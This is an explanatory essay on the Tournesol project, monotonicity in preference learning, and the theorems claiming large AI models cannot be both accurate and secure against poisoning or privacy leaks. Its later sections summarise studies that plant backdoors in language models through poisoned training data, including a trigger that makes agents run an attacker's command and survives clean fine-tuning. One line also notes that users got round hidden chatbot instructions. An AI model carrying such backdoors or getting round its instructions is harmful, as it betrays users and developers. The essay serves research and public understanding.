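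That audience has not come, at least not through the browser extension. Firefox Stats' *Tournesol Extension* listed 2,647 users on Firefox and 5,326 on Chrome when the extension's current version dated from September 2023. On Chrome, the extension's store page showed 4,000 users in April 2025, and ExtScope's *Tournesol Extension* gave about 3,000 in early June 2026. On Firefox, the extension's page showed 1,968 users in December 2025 and 1,707 in May 2026. The combined total fell by roughly two fifths, from nearly 8,000 to about 4,700. Installing the extension isn't the same as contributing, and some people use only the website, but the numbers are tiny next to YouTube's audience.

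The ratings are also sparse. One contributor, posting in a forum called *Tournesol* on the discussion network Lemmy, had made about 500 comparisons of some 200 videos since January 2023, and was the only person to have compared about half of them. Another video featured in the forum ranked 209th of all time on the Tournesol site, with a score of 37 based on 136 comparisons by 47 people. Fake trust equivalent to four accounts could matter quite a lot in a group of 47.

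Hoang and colleagues expected young men who are comfortable with technology to be overrepresented among contributors, and in 2021 a few people were already supplying most of the ratings. Relying on trusted email addresses probably also favors people at universities and other institutions. The team considered giving more weight to members of underrepresented groups and, as El Mhamdi had suggested earlier, to experts on subjects such as vaccines. Either change might improve the scores, but someone would have to verify what contributors say about themselves. The email check makes fake accounts harder to create but does not prove that each account belongs to a different person.

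Contributors also tended to rate videos they thought worth recommending, which helps people looking for something good to watch. But the project also aimed to identify videos that algorithms should stop promoting, and the data on those are likely to be the worst. A video gets no useful score if nobody compares it with others, and the people best placed to mark down the autism video may never open it.

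No study seems to have measured whether Tournesol changes what people watch, and one would be hard to do well because people who install the extension probably like this sort of video already. Tournesol also has no control over YouTube's own ranking. In the book's terms, Hoang and his colleagues have done the easier task of building a beneficial algorithm, but have not yet made YouTube's existing one beneficial. Their most solid results so far are the public dataset and the methods they developed to score it.

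### Hoang's work since

Those methods led to research that reaches beyond video. Tournesol's scores don't cover videos that nobody has compared, and in 2021 the team hoped to fill the gap with information such as a video's channel or captions. Fageot and colleagues show that using such information can lower a video's score when a contributor prefers it. For example, a model might score videos only by multiplying their length by a learned number. If a contributor prefers a one-hour video to a two-hour one, the learned number has to turn negative to put the shorter video ahead, and both scores fall below zero.

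A model is monotone if preferring a video never lowers its score. Fageot and colleagues prove that certain models can be monotone and still score videos that nobody has compared. In one of them, a video's score is the sum of a score for its channel and a correction for the video itself. In tests on synthetic data, their approach was more accurate than the older model, especially when there were few comparisons. Tournesol also has few comparisons, though its real contributors are likely to be less well behaved than simulated ones.

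Companies also train language models on comparisons, by showing people two answers and adjusting the model toward the preferred one. Hoang and El Mhamdi both worked on *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025), which tested six versions of Meta's Llama models on a public set of such preferences. The team recorded the scores of the chosen and rejected answers before and after each training step. Sometimes the chosen answer's score went down, and sometimes the rejected answer's score went up. Other researchers had already seen this effect.

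Bareilles and colleagues then proved a weaker guarantee for a broad class of training methods. Under mild assumptions, adding a comparison with a very small weight never narrows the gap between the preferred answer and the other one. Both answers' scores can still fall. For example, if the preferred answer drops from 5 to 4 and the other from 3 to 1, the gap widens from 2 to 3. The guarantee applies once training has fully settled, so it does not rule out odd behaviour in any single step. If an honest answer can hurt the option they favour, people who supply judgments have a reason to answer tactically, which makes the data less trustworthy.

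Hoang's writing for general readers has become more openly political. In March 2024 he published *La dictature des algorithmes* ("the dictatorship of algorithms") with Jean-Lou Fourquet. The publisher calls its subject the civilisational issue of the century and says that algorithms dangerous to humanity have controlled people's attention for a decade. The title is much darker than *Le fabuleux chantier* ("the fabulous endeavour"), but the main concern is still recommendation algorithms and the danger is still one that already exists. Hoang also wrote a chapter for *Penser l'intelligence artificielle*, a 2026 collective volume.

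The Tournesol Association has backed a demand for algorithmic pluralism, which means letting people choose who ranks what they see on a platform. Its name appears with those of the head of Radio France and several digital-rights groups on a page about the idea from AI Forensics, an organisation that investigates platforms' algorithms. The demand could matter more to Tournesol than any improvement in its scoring, because if YouTube had to offer that choice, Tournesol could compete to rank videos there without first persuading each viewer to install an extension.

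## The case that large models cannot be made secure

The Tournesol team's rule was that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on uncontrolled data. El Mhamdi led Hoang and several colleagues in giving a mathematical argument for something close to this rule in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (September 2022, revised May 2023). They argue that nobody can build a very large trained model that is both highly accurate and secure, whether it writes text like ChatGPT or ranks videos like YouTube's recommender.

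"Safety" here means only that malicious data cannot change what a model learns and that the model does not reveal private information from its training data. The theorems have no bearing on whether a capable system might pursue goals its makers did not intend.

The argument starts from the claim that a very accurate model has to memorise a lot, because many facts appear only once or twice in the training data and cannot be worked out from general patterns. Users produced most of this data. Some of it is sensitive, and some comes from fake accounts. Even honest users differ greatly in language, opinions and habits, which the authors call heterogeneity.

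Training then combines everyone's data by averaging their gradients. If g_n is user n's gradient, with one entry for each of the model's parameters, the computer adjusts the model at each step using

(g_1 + g_2 + … + g_N) / N

It does this many thousands of times. Anyone who can shift the average can influence what the model learns.

The authors extend the argument from averaging to learning in general with a simple learning problem. Each user has a point x_n, and the model is a single point θ that should minimise the total squared distance to all of them. The best θ is the average of the points, so a method that could learn securely on every problem could also average securely. If secure averaging is impossible, no such method exists. This rules out a guarantee that covers every problem, but leaves open whether a developer could secure one particular task, such as predicting the next word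 of a text.

### Poisoning

Suppose that f of the N users are malicious and that no vector is longer than Δ. An algorithm has to estimate the average of the honest users' vectors without knowing who is honest. El Mhamdi and his co-authors prove that no algorithm can guarantee a squared error of at most

f²Δ² / (2(N − f)²)

The proof takes one set of data and explains it in two ways. Let u be a vector of length 1. A large group of N − f users sends −Δu, and a small group of f users sends Δu. If the small group is malicious, the honest average is −Δu. But the small group may be honest, with f malicious users hiding in the large group and sending the same vector as everyone else there. The honest average is then

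((N − 2f)(−Δu) + fΔu) / (N − f) = −Δu + 2fΔu / (N − f)

The algorithm receives the same vectors in both cases, so it must give the same answer. The two honest averages are 2fΔ/(N − f) apart, and no answer can be closer than half that distance to both, so the error is at least fΔ/(N − f) in at least one case. The square of fΔ/(N − f) is twice the bound in the theorem.

For example, 999 users send −1 and one user sends 1. If the user who sent 1 is malicious, the average of the honest users is −1. If one of the other users is malicious instead, the honest average is about −0.998. The best answer is about −0.999, which is wrong by 0.001 in either case.

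The authors apply this to a model with 10¹² parameters. They assume that Δ² is about as large as the number of parameters, as it would be if each entry of a vector were around 1. With one malicious user in a thousand, the squared error is at least

(1/999)² × 10¹² ≈ 10⁶

The vectors are up to a million long, so a squared error of a million means an error of about a thousand, or one part in a thousand. A thousandth of the users therefore get about a thousandth of the influence. Even a crude defence, which shortens any vector longer than Δ to length Δ and then takes a plain average, keeps the error below 2fΔ/N, roughly twice the minimum possible in this worst case.

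An error of that size can still matter because honest users' vectors point in different directions and partly cancel out. If their average has a length of only a thousand, the error is as large as the average, and attackers could cancel the whole step. This is most likely late in training, when the average gradient is close to zero. Real harm would require two more things that the theorem does not establish: the errors would have to add up over many steps without honest data correcting them, and they would have to push the model toward something an attacker wants, such as recommending the autism video.

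Attackers usually supply text and clicks and cannot send gradients directly. Hoang had helped prove that malicious data can do as much damage as malicious gradients, but only under assumptions that neural networks do not satisfy. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) partly closed this gap in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*. In a worst-case setting, they reduced neural networks to random guessing by poisoning as little as 1% of the data.

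The 2023 paper acknowledges that homogeneous data can be secured. If most users are honest, and each supplies plenty of data drawn from the same distribution, their vectors lie close together and malicious ones are hard to disguise. The second explanation in the proof would then fail, because honest users could no longer be split between −Δu and Δu. The paper describes such uniformity as unrealistic for most large models.

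The proof would also not hold if a developer knew from outside information which users were trustworthy, and so could tell the two cases apart. The authors therefore want more databases of human judgments like Tournesol's, and research on "proof of personhood", which would give every person one verifiable digital identity.

Experiments since then suggest that poisoning is easier than the theorem implies. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally, although the largest had trained on over twenty times more clean text than the smallest.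 With 100 documents the attack failed.

For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. If that were the share of malicious users, the error guaranteed by the theorem would be less than two millionths of Δ. In the theorem, the damage depends on the attackers' share of the data, but Souly and colleagues found that it depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share. These results support the authors' warning much better than the authors' explanation of it. Gibberish is fairly harmless, though, and further training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

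El Mhamdi has also worked on using poisoning to protect data. In *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier et al., 2025), he and his colleagues sought to let the owner of a dataset find out whether a company had trained a model on it. By altering less than 0.005% of the training tokens, they taught models of up to 1.4 billion parameters to give secret responses to secret prompts, with no significant loss on standard benchmarks. To use the method, the owner needs to know the model's architecture and how it splits text into tokens. These prompts and responses never appeared in the training text, so a developer would not find them by searching the data.

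### Privacy

The second theorem concerns differential privacy, the guarantee that removing one person's data barely changes an algorithm's output. Let M be an algorithm that uses some randomness. It satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every dataset x, every user n and every set X of possible outputs,

P(M(x) ∈ X) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x without n) ∈ X) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. If δ is negligible and ε is 0.1, including someone's data makes any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely. If ε is 2, the limit is about 7.4 times. The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is to limit the size of each contribution and add random noise to their average.

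The noise makes the average less accurate. Adapting an earlier result, El Mhamdi and his colleagues state that for any differentially private way of averaging, some dataset gives an expected squared error of at least a constant times

σ(ε, δ) × d × Δ² / (N² × (log 2d)⁴)

where d is the number of parameters and σ never gets smaller as privacy gets stricter. If Δ² grows in proportion to d, the error is roughly d²/N². They conclude that accuracy requires far more users than parameters, which is impossible with trillions of parameters.

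This conclusion also depends on measuring the error in absolute terms. With 10¹² parameters and a billion users, and ignoring σ, the constant and the logarithm, the squared error is 10²⁴/10¹⁸, or 10⁶, which is again a millionth of Δ². Relative to Δ², the bound is d/N², which is small when N is much larger than the square root of d. Here that square root is a million, and large platforms have many more users than that. As with poisoning, the error may still be large compared with a short average vector, and strict privacy makes it larger. But the bound alone does not show that private training must fail.

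Google has since trained a small language model this way from the start. Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe a model with a billion parameters and a guarantee of ε ≤ 2. They averaged about 518,000 passages of text at each of 100,000 steps. Their noise setting was 0.614, so the total length of the noise at each step, as a fraction of the largest contribution allowed, was about

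0.614 × √10⁹ / 518,000 ≈ 0.04

With a trillion parameters and the same settings, the fraction would be about 1.2, and the noise would be longer than any single contribution. Bringing the fraction back to 0.04 would require batches about 32 times larger. Noise doesn't translate directly into lost accuracy, but the calculation shows why private training gets harder as models grow.

VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, got 40%, and GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019, got 6%. On a set of easy science questions, they scored 52%, 71% and 51% respectively. Gemma 3 is also a newer design, so privacy may not account for the whole gap. Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training is roughly five years behind ordinary training. But they detected no memorisation in VaultGemma when they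 gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50, exactly or nearly so. Every non-private Gemma model they compared had memorised some passages.

Private training also seems to make models state more falsehoods. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) further trained a 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles that were new to it. They had it write articles on the same topics and checked its claims against the originals. For articles about AI, the original supported 37.7% of the claims after ordinary training, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The drop at ε = 16 was too small to be statistically reliable, but human raters also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. VaultGemma was also less factual than the non-private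 Gemma models.

Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones, so a private model does not simply leave out what it failed to learn. A fact had to recur several times in the training data before a private model learned it. This fits the 2023 paper's claim that accuracy depends on memorisation, at least for rare facts.

VaultGemma is therefore a weak counterexample. El Mhamdi and his co-authors want a guarantee that covers everything a person contributed, with ε much smaller than 1. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one passage of 1,024 tokens, and some documents appeared up to seven times in its training data. Adding up the privacy loss for seven copies gives ε = 14, which allows an outcome to become 1.2 million times as likely. More careful accounting can give a lower ε, but the protection still weakens with every copy.

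Even perfect differential privacy would not solve a problem the authors consider fundamental, which is that one person's secrets can be in other people's data. For example, parents write to each other about a child's health, and police in California identified a serial killer through relatives' DNA when they had no record of his own. The authors are particularly worried about smart keyboards, which learn from what people type before a messaging app encrypts it.

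### The fixes they distrusted

Developers had mostly dealt with these problems by finding bad outputs and correcting them, which the authors compare to alchemy. Testing cannot cover every input, because 15% of the searches Google receives each day are new. On YouTube, a search for "climate change" returned scientific videos while "climate manipulation" returned mostly unscientific ones, so an auditor who tried only the first would miss the unscientific videos. Corrections can also disappear when a company updates its model.

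Companies also give chatbots hidden instructions on how to behave. The authors called this poor engineering because users had got round such instructions with very basic tricks. They thought fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller and more reliable dataset, reduced harm but did not guarantee much.

Later work supports their argument about fine-tuning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the text in the first stage of training, then used only clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived this later training. With one kind of trigger, the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts, compared with 13% for the smallest model. With another kind, the largest model's figure was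 about 10%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

The attack still had some success when Hu and colleagues poisoned only 0.0005% of the text, or about 500,000 tokens. That is close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents of the earlier experiment. Their models were much smaller than the leading ones, and they added the poisoned text directly to the training data. A real attacker would have to get it past a company's filters.

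The authors thought it more promising to teach models what people consider sensitive or harmful. But they thought nobody had a reliable way to do this, and that the main thing missing was a database like Tournesol's. Even such a database might not be enough. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far stops helping the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. As in their earlier work, the outcome depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. A model of human judgments could be accurate on average and still be dangerous to maximise if it is occasionally very wrong.

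### Google and the call for a moratorium

Because El Mhamdi worked part-time at Google, the paper needed the company's approval. According to a footnote in the 2023 version, this process held the paper up for a long time. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that Google's reviewers had asked El Mhamdi for substantial changes. He refused, released the paper through École Polytechnique and later resigned from Google, partly over what he called research censorship. He told the newspaper that companies were deploying AI too early and that its risks far exceeded its benefits.

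The dispute does not affect whether the theorems are right, but it helps explain the paper's call for scientists and journalists to watch for conflicts of interest and to be more sceptical when companies claim that a system is private or safe.

The authors ask regulators to presume that large models break the law, including data-protection and anti-discrimination law, until their developers prove otherwise. A well-funded independent agency would certify each model before anyone could sell it, as with aircraft and medicines. This comparison is hard to reconcile with their criticism of testing, because regulators approve medicines on the evidence of trials, without mathematical proof. They could answer that an attacker, unlike a disease, looks for the cases a trial missed. But if no accurate large model can be secure, none could pass a strict test, and regulators would have to decide how much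 risk to accept, with little help from the theorems.

They also call on developers to stop deploying and selling large AI models at scale, in both the public and private sectors. The moratorium would cover any model with very many parameters that learns mostly from varied, user-generated data. This includes YouTube's recommender, which Hoang and El Mhamdi wanted to improve in 2019, when they thought almost nobody could switch it off.

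The book had argued that slowing AI could not work on a large scale, because money, rivalry and the hope of real benefits all drive it. The moratorium does not strictly contradict this, since it would still allow research. But sales pay for much of the research, so a ban on deployment would slow development too. On rivalry, the paper dismisses the "AI race" as hype and suggests that the Chinese government cared more about controlling these systems than about releasing them quickly. On money, the authors point to tobacco, where scientists openly called for bans despite a powerful industry. They don't explain how a moratorium would hold if some competitors ignored it.

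No moratorium followed, but outside restraint has gained support inside the industry. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers increasingly believed that they could not safely slow down on their own, and were urging governments and rival companies to impose limits on everyone. They gave a reason the book also gives, that a company which slows down alone risks falling behind. Their main fear was losing control of AI, which is a different danger from poisoning or leaked data.
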